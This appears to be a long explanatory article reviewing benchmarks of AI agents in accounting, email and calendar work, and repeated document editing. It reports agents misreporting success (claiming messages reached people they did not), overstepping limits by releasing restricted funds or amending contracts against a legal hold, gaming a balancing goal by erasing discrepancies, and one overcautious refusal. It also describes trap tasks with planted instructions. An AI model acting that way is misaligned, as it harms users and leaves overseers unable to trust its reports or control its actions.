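In one task, a donor had restricted $15,000, and releasing it required the donor's written authorization. Claude Fable 5 found a report by the program director, treated it as that authorization and released the money. But a program director normally works for the organization that wants to spend the money, so their report can't replace the donor's consent. If the entry had gone into a real ledger, the accounts would have shown $15,000 as free to spend when it wasn't.

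Rule-based checks would probably miss this error because the amount is right, the entry balances and no money has left the bank. As with the consulting invoice in *TRACE*, the agent found something that looked like permission and didn't check whether it came from the right person.

The other example is a fictional law firm closing its December books, a practice company outside the 160 scored tasks. Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and recover them later. This firm's rules are to record such costs in account 1300 as an asset, because the client owes the money. The agent had to compare the firm's list of these costs with the ledger and check whether any were recorded as ordinary expenses.

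Muse Spark 1.1 made 41 tool calls. It found that the list and account 1300 both showed a balance of $0.00 and concluded that they agreed. It also found three mislabeled transactions totaling $2,950, and reported that no dollar amount in the ledger needed to change.

Fees of $23,500 for contract attorneys on one client's case were in account 5000, an expense account, but belonged in account 1300, an asset account, so the firm's profit and assets were both $23,500 too low. The balances matched only because the fees were missing from both records. The agent had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the fees. It then took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong, although its instructions were to check for costs recorded in the wrong place.

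This answer missed the error the task was about but still met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 45.8%. The criteria all carry equal weight, so a score of 56.4% doesn't mean the agent found 56.4% of what mattered. A busy reviewer could also find the answer convincing, since it lists several balances that do agree and corrects a small mistake.

In seven of the 74 failures, the agent worked out a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it. Different models also made some of the same errors. In a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole company, so comparing their answers would not have caught the error.

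### How much the low scores prove

The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the scores don't describe an ordinary month's work. Leading models scored consistently high on the initial 599 candidate tasks. The researchers then had three models attempt the tasks and kept the companies where those models did worst on the 16 hardest. A company whose books are mostly rent, salaries and repeat purchases should expect better results, though the test can't measure how much better.

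The agents also had to finish every task without asking a person anything. In an office, an accountant unsure about the $15,000 could ask whether the donor had agreed in writing. The benchmark gave no credit for asking such questions, and the researchers removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information.

This restriction also made the test easier in one way, because the files for every remaining task contained everything needed to solve it. Real companies lose receipts and forget to write down decisions. Wan and colleagues found that an agent that can ask questions doesn't necessarily do so.

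Experienced accountants could do these tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' low scores. As a quality check, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch, using only the request and the company's files. Their answers fully matched the answer key on 19 tasks and differed on three of the 19 criteria for the remaining task. The best model solved 9.5% of tasks in one attempt. The human sample covers only 20 tasks and used experts rather than typical bookkeepers, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

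The marking may have lowered the Pass^8 figures considerably. The model that marked the answers agreed with human experts on 97.1% of criteria, but it rejected 21 of the 820 that the experts considered met, or 2.6%. For a task with ten criteria to count as solved in all eight attempts, the model must mark 80 criteria as met. If its errors were random, even a flawless agent would get all 80 only about 12% of the time (0.974⁸⁰). The model probably makes the same error on similar answers, so the effect should be smaller. Marking errors can't explain the low scores for single attempts, since the same flawless agent would pass a single attempt about 77% of the time.

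Newer models do better on the same kind of work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon as meeting 71.5% of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 70.4%, with margins of error of almost five points. But the test has changed since July. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, it now has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs instead of three, so part of the rise from 56.4% may come from the choice of tasks. Mercor also says the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

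AI agents can be much more consistent in other office work. Mercor (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a Pass^4 of 56.3% on a related test of professional tasks outside accounting. That figure isn't comparable with the Pass^8 scores above, because the tasks differ and succeeding four times is easier than eight, but it suggests that the Pass^8 of 2.6% from July is a poor guide to what agents can do in general.

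### Sums, documents and the choice of account

Other tests separate the parts of bookkeeping that APEX-Accounting combines. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents supporting each one and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. Most of the models were small or already old, and GPT-5 ran with little reasoning.

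The researchers scored two balance sheets for each of 480 bundles, the one the model reported and one they calculated from the model's own entries using ordinary software.

| Model | Reported balance sheet right | Balance sheet calculated from its entries right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
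| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

Four models often wrote entries that added up to the right totals but reported the wrong ones. A company can avoid most of these errors by letting its accounting software do the adding. Even then, Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on this measure, would have produced a correct balance sheet only 54.8% of the time. The balance sheets it reported itself were right for 95% of the simplest bundles and 2% of the hardest.

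Citations were a bigger problem. In a smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. Wrong citations don't change the balance sheet, but they make review slower and less reliable. A reviewer may find nothing in the cited document that supports the entry, or may accept the entry because the document looks plausible.

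Another 230 bundles contained a contradiction that made a valid balance sheet impossible, such as an expired tax exemption certificate that the company was still using. The right response was to report the contradiction and stop. The models recognized that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts (80%). They identified a bank statement whose closing balance didn't match its transactions 98% of the time, but a tax refund claim that the documents didn't support only 23% of the time.

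Tumpati and colleagues also tried telling models how far their reported balance sheets differed from the ones their entries implied. With one chance to revise, three models got 30 to 33 percentage points more balance sheets right. But the same feedback made Claude Haiku 4.5 52 points worse at identifying contradictions, and Qwen 3 235B 17 points worse. The models tended to remove the difference instead of questioning the documents. Companies should therefore be careful about giving an agent the goal of balancing the ledger, because it can do that without finding out what went wrong.

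Choosing the right account is a separate weakness, which Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) measured on real ledgers in *Crypto Accounting Bench*. In September 2026, they gave 12 models the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organizations. Each model had three attempts to reproduce the entry the organization had posted. The evidence included a history of similar transactions and the organization's full list of accounts, with a median of 569 accounts.

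In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account was right only 56.3% of the time. Over all 4,248 attempts, the models got that account wrong 1,997 times and an amount wrong 198 times. They often picked a generic account where the organization used a specific one. For example, two payments that look identical may belong to different accounts because they come from different trading strategies.

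The 12 models had similar average marks, ranging from 71.9% to 77.4%, with Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest. Kimi K3 produced at least one fully passing entry for 56.8% of the transactions, more than any other model. The average marks are rather generous. When the researchers replaced every amount in correct entries with 999.99, most types of entry still scored 85% or 90%.

Part of the difficulty is that answers are graded against whatever the organization posted. Some of those choices may be debatable, and a newly hired accountant might get them wrong too, but could ask a colleague and remember the answer. Following the company's conventions also matters for the books themselves, because months are hard to compare when the same cost is recorded in different accounts.

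These results suggest that a reviewer should spend less time on arithmetic, which software can check, and more on whether each entry is in the right account and has the right supporting documents. An entry in the wrong account still balances, so the software won't flag it. Khattab and colleagues advise companies to keep human review and a way to reverse entries, even for models that pass their test.

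### Accountants who work with AI

The evidence is more favorable when accountants use AI and remain responsible for the books. Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in accounting* (Journal of Accounting Research, 2026) found that accountants who used AI bookkeeping software supported more clients and finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality, and their ledgers contained 12% more detail. The quality of the accounts didn't fall and in many cases improved.

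A faster close also limits how far an error can spread. If the accountant finds January's mistake a week earlier, fewer February entries depend on it. Accountants who choose to use AI might have been faster anyway, which may explain some of the benefit. More importantly, the software in this study produced drafts that the accountants could override. They spent some of the time they saved on checking, so the results don't show what would have happened without the accountants.

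Vendors' tests of models working alone are less encouraging. Digits, which sells AI accounting software, tested 19 general models on classifying transactions (deciding, for example, that a payment to Uber is a travel expense). Public Accountant reported in October 2025 that the models classified 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, and none got more than 70% right. At that rate, a business with 300 transactions a month would have at least 90 in the wrong category. Digits' own system did better, partly because it blocked categories that weren't on the client's list of accounts. Companies can restrict a general model in the same way, but the model can still choose the wrong account from the list.

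DualEntry, another seller of accounting software, tested 19 general models on 101 workflows, from classifying transactions to closing the month. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* gives the best score as 77.3%, but DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* says no model exceeded 70%. They may describe different versions of the test. Either way, an average over such different jobs is of little use to a company that wants to automate only one of them.

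Customers can't always tell whether software or a person did their bookkeeping, so claims that it is fully automatic need particular care. ScaleFactor, an American startup, raised $100 million to automate accounting before it closed. According to Public Accountant, Forbes alleged that the company had hired low-paid bookkeepers in the Philippines and presented their work as the output of AI.

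## Email and calendar assistants

The supplier who sent the invoice also asked for half an hour next Tuesday to discuss prices. Two colleagues then joined the email thread, and the company's buyer told an agent to "find a time with the people in this thread and invite them". The agent has to find the thread, identify the people in it, check when they are free, create the event and reply.

Each step in arranging a meeting takes at least one tool call, which succeeds when the mail or calendar software accepts the request and returns an answer. Every call can succeed even when the meeting is arranged incorrectly. The software can reject an event on 31 February, but it cannot detect that the buyer meant a different Tuesday.

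### From the thread to the invitation

The agent usually starts with a search. If it searches for the supplier's name and the word "prices", the top result may be last year's negotiation, with a contact who has since left. Everything the agent does next then concerns the wrong conversation, even though the search worked.

The phrase "the people in this thread" is also ambiguous. One person may have been copied only for information, and the company may employ two people named John. *ASPERA*, a 2025 test of office assistants built on older OpenAI models, includes a case in which an assistant assumed that the user belonged to the sales team and scheduled a meeting with the wrong people.

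Checking availability is harder because the agent often has access to only some of the calendars. It can read the buyer's but probably not the supplier's, so the times it finds may suit only the buyer. In another *ASPERA* case, o1-mini gave the wrong date for a meeting between two colleagues because it searched the user's calendar instead of theirs.

An agent that can't see people's calendars has to ask when they are free. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arranging meetings among several people who revealed their availability gradually. The agents had trouble noticing what information was missing and sometimes settled on a time prematurely.

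Time zones can also cause errors. If a supplier in New York tells a company in London that 3 pm works, an agent that books 3 pm London time puts the meeting at 10 am in New York, five hours too early. For a few weeks each year the time difference is four hours, because the two countries change their clocks on different dates.

A calendar accepts almost any event with a valid date, even if it is a mistake. In *ASPERA*, GPT-4o-mini was asked to add mentoring sessions with no end date, but it made up an end date and scheduled only six months of sessions. Another model booked two meetings at the same time on a Monday that had already passed.

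An assistant can report that it completed a task when it didn't, which leaves the user no reason to check. In *ClawsBench*, a test of office agents (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find the right channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. They sent their messages to Slack's own automated account instead and reported that the intended person had received them.

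### Successful calls and failed tasks

*EmailBench*, published by Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft in September 2026, measured the gap between successful calls and successful tasks. The benchmark has 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox modelled on that of an executive at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox holds 65 invented emails, with 15 related calendar events and 15 contacts.

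The agents had 46 tools for handling items such as messages, events, contacts and folders. They attempted each task once, in at most 15 rounds, and couldn't ask the user questions. Automatic checks examined the final records or the answer, and a language model judged the work against written criteria. An attempt passed if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1 and met every requirement marked as critical.

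| Configuration | All tasks passed | Calls that succeeded | Writing messages (15 tasks) | Changing the calendar (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.5% | 99.7% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.6% | 99.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 28.2% | 96.8% | 46.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 27.7% | 94.1% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7% | 95.4% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
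| GPT-5.2 | 22.8% | 92.4% | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| o3 | 22.3% | 95.8% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 20.9% | 92.1% | 53.3% | 8.3% |

Four of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls failed, so failed calls can explain at most four of its 137 failed tasks. In the rest, the agent stopped too soon, gave a wrong answer, or did something the software allowed but the task didn't call for.

All eight configurations did better at writing messages than at changing the calendar. One likely reason is that an email can be worded in many acceptable ways, while a meeting usually has one right set of people and few right times. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The calendar figures come from only 12 tasks, so the best result, 25%, is three passes. For Sonnet 4.5, a standard 95% interval runs from about 5% to 45% for calendar changes and from 48% to 89% for messages.

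Tasks that involved more kinds of records were harder too. Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.7% of tasks that involved one kind, such as messages alone, and 16.7% of those that involved three. The buyer's request probably involves three: messages, contacts and the calendar. But the groups contain different tasks, so the extra records may not be the cause of the lower pass rate.

Some failures were more dangerous than others. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each failed 71 tasks, about a third of the total, without calling any tools. Those failures left the buyer without a meeting but didn't change anyone's calendar. Of Sonnet 4.5's 137 failures, 130 came after it had started using tools, so it may already have changed something.

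In one of those failures, the user wanted three new folders and a set of emails sorted into them in a fixed order. Sonnet 4.5 created the folders and moved some messages, then listed the inbox again and created the same three folders a second time. It made 29 calls before it ran out of rounds, and its last message said it would continue fetching emails. All six automatic checks passed because they tested whether the folders existed and whether enough messages had moved. Only the model judge flagged the job as unfinished.

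### How far to trust these rates

The folder task also shows a flaw in the test. The simulated mailbox kept showing messages as they were at the start, so an agent that moved an email and looked again could still find it in its old place. Sonnet 4.5 may have repeated itself partly because its work seemed to have had no effect.

Another 54 tasks didn't fit the test environment. Nineteen involved shared task boards, which the agents had no tools for, and six needed other missing tools. Thirty concerned a different user, although the agents always saw the same executive's mailbox. One task is counted in two of these groups.

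Leaving out these 54 unsuitable tasks lowers the scores. Sonnet 4.5 passed 48.1% of them but only 28.3% of the other 152, and all the other configurations showed the same pattern. Softer grading may be part of the reason, since the model judge alone determined the result for 43% of the 54 tasks, compared with 13% of the rest. These differences cast some doubt on the passes.

Calendar tasks had a separate problem because the software that built the calendar dropped fractions of an hour. A meeting from 9:00 to 9:30 would start and end at 9:00, and four of the 15 events had no duration. An agent looking for a free half-hour could reasonably treat 9:00 as free, but the grading criteria counted it as busy. With so few calendar tasks, a handful of such conflicts would change the pass rate a lot.

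The grading also had faults. One automatic check was meant to find any percentage in the answer, but it searched for the literal text of the pattern and rejected an answer containing "100.0%". The model judge received at most 100 characters of each call's details and 200 of its result, and no human experts checked the judge's marks. The judge could also be too lenient, since work it rated half right could pass.

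These faults push the scores in both directions, so fixing them wouldn't only raise the results. They are also unlikely to explain the whole gap between the success rates for calls and tasks. Even if half of Sonnet 4.5's failed tasks were really successes, it would have passed about two-thirds of the tasks, compared with 99.7% of calls.

The percentages describe eight older configurations in one imperfect test, so they are not failure rates for Outlook, Gmail or any other office product. The agents worked from very short, general instructions. A commercial assistant may have better instructions and may ask the user to confirm each event.

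Calendar scores were much higher in another test, *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), which had nine models write code to operate copies of four real services, including Google Calendar. On 60 calendar tasks, average scores ranged from 41 out of 100 for Llama 4 Scout to 88 for DeepSeek V3.2. In one task, the agent had to find out when a colleague was free on Saturday evening, book a session then, create and share a new calendar, update one event and delete another.

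The grading compared all the records before and after the task, and failed the agent for any change that the task didn't call for. The calendar scores aren't pass rates. Over all four services, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 88 but passed 76% of the tasks.

Agent-Diff and EmailBench have no models in common, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the models and how much from the tests. Still, DeepSeek V3.2's result strongly suggests that current models can make ordinary calendar changes. A company would learn more from testing an assistant on copies of its own calendars than from either benchmark's average.

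### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can fail a task by doing nothing or by sending a confidential file to a stranger. A benchmark from April 2026 by Li, Choe and colleagues scores these outcomes separately. It has 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. Twenty are ordinary office tasks, and the other 24 contain a trap, such as an emailed request to forward internal finances. On the tasks with traps, an agent scores zero for doing nothing and below zero for doing something harmful.

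The researchers tested six models five times on each task. These are the results when the models ran in OpenClaw, software that connects a model to such services, with full instructions:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Trap tasks with a harmful action | Trap tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
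| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Models that completed more tasks did not necessarily do less harm. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion rate and tied for the highest rate of harmful actions, at 23%. The ranking of the models is uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus's harmful action rate runs from 8% to 40%. GPT-5.4's low rate is partly due to 39 runs in which it refused to continue after a technical warning that it ignored in other software.

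Some of the harmful actions would be hard for a user to notice. When asked for a one-time mailbox cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters. The inbox would look tidy that day, but the filters would also apply to new mail, and one could hide next month's invoice.

Other errors concerned who receives a message. Some agents removed budget figures from an email but still sent it to people outside the company, or copied in an address that an attacker had planted. This is the same problem the buyer had in identifying the people in a thread, but mistakes here are more serious.

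Without any guidance on how to use the services, the models in OpenClaw completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks and rarely did anything harmful, largely because they did so little. With documentation, they completed more tasks but also took more harmful actions. Adding ten general rules, such as ignoring instructions hidden in documents, then reduced the harmful actions.

One of those rules, meant to stop attackers by having the model ignore hidden instructions, also led it to ignore a legitimate safeguard. A legal review barred staff from amending some contracts until the client had received notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found this warning, classified it as a hidden instruction, and changed all five contracts.

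Agents completed tasks that combined several services 23 percentage points less often than tasks in a single service, and took harmful actions about 10 points more often. One task that combined services required the agent to read a duty rota, check the calendar for holidays, look through Slack for agreed swaps and post a new rota. No model completed it in any of the 33 setups. This task resembles the buyer's request, in which the information is also in several places and people have agreed some of it informally.

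The rates of harmful actions don't show how often agents would cause harm in an ordinary week, because the researchers designed the traps to provoke mistakes. They also refined the agents' instructions on many of the same tasks, which may make the completion rates too high. Only three of the 44 tasks used the calendar alone, and none of those had a trap, so the benchmark is better evidence of overreach in email than in calendars. There are also real cases of overreach in email, such as an agent that deleted hundreds of messages.

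### The same request on another day

In the study of agents repeating the same office tasks, Yagubyan used two measures of consistency. The first compares the order of the tools in each pair of runs:

similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one list into the other) / (length of the longer list)

A change means adding, removing or replacing one tool. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The second measure is the share of details filled in by the agent, such as names and dates, that two runs have in common.

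Scheduling was the most consistent of the five types of task, averaging 0.91 for the tools and 0.77 for the details. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored 0.79 and 0.52. The clarity of the request affected the score for details more than the choice of model did. Users could probably get steadier results by naming the people, the length of the meeting and the days that would suit.

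Agents may be less reliable at scheduling than these results suggest, however. All four scheduling tasks gave the date or range of dates, and the simulated calendar took a title, date, time, duration and attendees but no time zone. The test therefore could not detect time zone errors.

The study's proposed monitoring method has the same limit. When two runs differed, 60% of the time they first did so within the first two steps. A company could therefore compare an agent's first two calls with the usual sequence and send unusual runs to a person. This would catch an agent that skips the contact list, but not one that calls the right tools in the right order and books the wrong Tuesday. Comparing the agents' final messages wouldn't help either, because fewer than 5% were identical even when the agents had used the same tools.

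### Double bookings and other people's assistants

Companies have good reason to want this work automated. *PEARL* (2026), a study of assistants that resolve conflicting invitations, cites figures showing that 43% of professionals spend at least three hours a week scheduling meetings. Some of its sources sell scheduling software, so the figure may be too high.

Earlier scheduling services relied partly on people. *ScheduleMe* (2025) cites a 2017 paper on one of them, Calendar.help, and the paper's title describes a scheduling agent "with humans in the loop". As with ScaleFactor's bookkeeping, a good result from such a service doesn't show what the software could have done alone.

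Newer assistants can still make basic errors. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* (2026) describes one user's attempt in July to add a cycling plan to a calendar. The Microsoft Outlook agent correctly found two rides in the first week, but scheduled both at the same time on Friday. Telling it not to double-book didn't help, and the user gave up.

The agent asks for confirmation whenever it creates an event, so in principle it was only drafting. But it asked only once for the two rides, which the user then discovered were at the same time. A confirmation is a weak check if it shows the new event without the rest of the day. One person's experience doesn't establish an error rate, but ordinary software could have prevented this error. A calendar can check for overlapping events before it saves anything, although that check doesn't determine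 which event should move.

That decision becomes a negotiation when the other person has an assistant too. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested how well four models represent a user in such negotiations. Each model had a list of its user's preferences for each time slot. The other assistant had the opposite preferences, and its first proposal always clashed with the user's calendar. At least three slots were free for both sides.

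The models almost always booked a meeting, but often at a poor time for their user. On a scale where 1 is the user's best available slot and 0 is the other side's, they averaged less than 0.5. An even compromise should score near 0.5, though a perfect score would be a poor goal because colleagues resent someone who always insists on the best slot. Instructing GPT-5.4 to check everything and argue for its user raised its score by 0.21, while GPT-4.1 barely improved.

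In one example, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar and double-booked its user. In other runs, it argued for the best slot but gave in too soon. Some of the assistants on the other side tried to manipulate the negotiation. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models rarely refused to negotiate with them, and three of the four accepted much worse times as a result. A buyer who checks only whether the meeting was booked would count most of these outcomes as successes.

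When a meeting involves more than two people, their assistants also have to book the same slot. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 time slots, could arrange five meetings one after another. Each meeting involved three of the five agents. The agents exchanged messages, then each entered the meeting in its own calendar. A meeting counted as arranged only if all three chose the same slot and every earlier meeting still matched across its participants' calendars.

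The seven models' success rates for scheduling meetings ranged from 77% to 93%. The agents worked in mixed teams, so each model's rate partly depends on the other agents in its team. Failures included agents entering the same meeting in different slots, using a slot that was already full, and not entering the meeting. Entering different slots should be less common in real offices, where one invitation usually puts the same event in every calendar.

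A more realistic danger is that an agent moves an existing meeting without telling the other participants. Agents did this 74 times in an earlier set of 504 games in which each team used a single model. One case led to failures in three consecutive rounds because the agents kept planning around calendars that no longer matched. The same could happen if the buyer let an agent move Wednesday's budget meeting to make room for the supplier. The other attendees might find out only when they arrived.

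A meeting that all the agents accept can still cause needless disruption. The researchers scored how disruptive it would be to move each existing appointment and calculated the least disruptive schedule possible. Even when an agent arranged all its meetings, it caused avoidable disruption to its user's calendar about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.4 Mini did worst when some appointments were much harder to move than others. It told its teammates about its own constraints in only 6% of messages, compared with 29% for the other models, so its teammates had little information for deciding whose appointment should move.

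A very simple program did better than the language models at arranging the meetings. Each participant's software sends the organizer a list of free slots and a rating of how disruptive it would be to clear each occupied one, and the organizer picks the slot with the lowest total. This arranged 100% of the meetings, using two messages per meeting. It works well because everyone reveals a good deal about their calendar. Two other programs that revealed almost nothing arranged only 46% to 63% of the meetings.

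Colleagues at the same company can often see when each other is free, so software could choose the meeting time and leave the model to read the thread and write the reply. The agent usually cannot see a supplier's calendar, so it has to ask for times by email and interpret the answer. Anyone checking the invitation before it goes out should therefore look first at the people, the date and the time zone.

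## Editing the same records many times, and letting a second model check them

Companies edit some documents for years. When a buyer and a supplier agree on new prices, for example, somebody updates the price list, and over the following months other people sort it, convert it to euros or split it by product. If a model rewrites the whole file each time, it can damage any line, so a correct entry can become wrong during an unrelated edit.

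Three Microsoft researchers measured this damage for 19 models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026). Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, calendars, recipes, computer code and sheet music.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Researchers normally write out the correct result by hand to test an edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its reverse. If a model makes both edits perfectly, the document returns to its original content, so any difference in content is damage the model caused.

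One of the test documents is the real ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. In one pair of edits, the model splits the ledger into files by expense category, then merges them back in date order in a new session with no memory of the first. Other pairs convert the amounts to euros and back, or split the ledger by the person reimbursed and merge it again. The model also receives related files it doesn't need, such as the expense policy, because office folders usually contain such files.

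A full run consists of ten pairs, or 20 edits, each starting from the result of the previous one. Most documents have fewer than ten different pairs, so some pairs repeat. For each kind of document, the researchers wrote software that extracts the content and scores how much of it still matches the original. Harmless changes don't lower the score. In a recipe, for example, 200 g of butter can become 0.2 kg, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

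The method misses some mistakes. If the model files a flight under meals and later merges the entry back unchanged, the ledger gets a perfect score even though the split was wrong. In about a sixth of the edits the researchers sampled, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the edit easier to reverse. Both problems make the scores too high. On the other hand, half of the edits only undo earlier ones, which people in an office rarely ask for, so 20 edits in the test aren't the same as 20 ordinary requests.

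### Damage after 20 edits

The table gives the average share of content that survived for eight of the models. The last column gives the share of runs with a large failure, meaning a pair of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
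| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a kind of document if at least 98% of the content survived all 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard for 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the only kind for which most models met it. Even 98% is lenient for accounts, since a 2% loss in a 500-entry ledger would affect about ten entries.

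Ledgers seem to be harder than average. In a separate test of single pairs of edits, GPT-5.2 preserved 91.5% of the content of structured records, which include ledgers, compared with 97.3% for science and engineering files. It preserved the least in everyday documents, which include calendars, at 89.9%.

As with the software company's first month of accounts, a short trial would have been misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved almost the same share of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64.1% and GPT-5 only 48.3%.

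Compounding the loss from the first pair of edits also gives a poor prediction, this time one that is too pessimistic. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content through its first pair. If it had lost the same share each time, 56% would have survived ten pairs (0.943¹⁰), but 71.5% did. Repetition probably explains part of the difference. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, and 66.9% when the edits varied. A company that uses a model for the same routine every month should therefore expect less damage than one that sends it varied requests.

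GPT-5.4 preserved less of the content in longer documents. The researchers tested it on five kinds of document, including ledgers, calendars and spreadsheets, in lengths from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments, of which a page of English has several hundred). After 20 edits, the shortest documents kept 91.4% of their content, and the longest kept only 59.9%. Leaving out irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. A company can apply both results by giving the model one month's entries instead of the whole ledger and leaving out files that the edit doesn't need.

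All of these models are at least several months old. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, tested in a version released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so models released since April may well do much better than those in the table.

### A few large failures

A few large failures caused more than 80% of the losses for every model, although the averages make the damage look gradual. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no large failures in 61.9% of its runs. It lost an average of 19.2 points to them across all its runs, or about 50 points per run that had any.

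Someone who tests a model by checking the ledger after the first pair of edits will usually find it in good order. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large failure in the first pair in only 6.5% of runs. Checking after every edit would catch more failures and leave a good copy to go back to.

Some kinds of damage are easier to notice than others. Laban and colleagues separated deletion from alteration by counting items such as ledger entries:

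deletion = 1 − coverage

alteration = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of entries left divided by the original number, capped at 1. If 95 of 100 entries remain and the score is 80%, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and alteration for the other 15. If a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same, so the formula classifies the error as alteration.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage done by two weak models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The better models did less damage, but a larger share of it was errors such as the wrong payee on a few lines of a ledger, which a reader is more likely to overlook than the loss of a third of the entries.

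Fixed rules like those for invoices can catch some of this. Counting the entries reveals deletions, and adding up the amounts reveals most changed figures, but neither check catches a changed date or payee. If an edit should only rearrange the ledger, ordinary software can also compare every entry before and after. For example, if the model splits the ledger by category, the new files together should contain exactly the old entries. The comparison doesn't show whether each entry is in the right category, which still takes judgement.

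### Tools and verification in real systems

Tools didn't help in the simple setup that Laban and colleagues tried, even though an agent can use search-and-replace to change one line without altering the others. The final scores of four GPT models were about 6 points lower on average when they could read files, write files and run code than when they had no tools. The best of the four, GPT-5.4, dropped from 71.5% to 68.3%.

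One reason is that the agents had two to five times as much text to process. They also still rewrote many files directly instead of using code. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The researchers left out edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so companies with simpler requests may benefit more from tools.

After the paper attracted a lot of discussion, Microsoft Research published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking in between. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% of the content under those conditions. The researchers stress that they didn't measure whether users would have been satisfied with the work, and that their simple tool setup doesn't represent products built for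 particular jobs, which can limit the damage with repeated verification, specialized tools and human oversight.

This is a fair correction to the more alarming readings of the paper. No sensible company would let a model rewrite its ledger 20 times without comparing the result with the original. But Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much the extra checks help, and Microsoft sells AI for office work. The test is also fairly close to the situation of a company that lets a model edit its files all year and opens them only to prepare the annual accounts.

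### A second model as the reviewer

The cheapest way to check the result is to have another model read it. DELEGATE-52 gives some idea of how well that works, because Laban and colleagues tried replacing their scoring software with a model. They gave GPT-5.4 the original and edited versions of 9,851 documents and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well the content matched.

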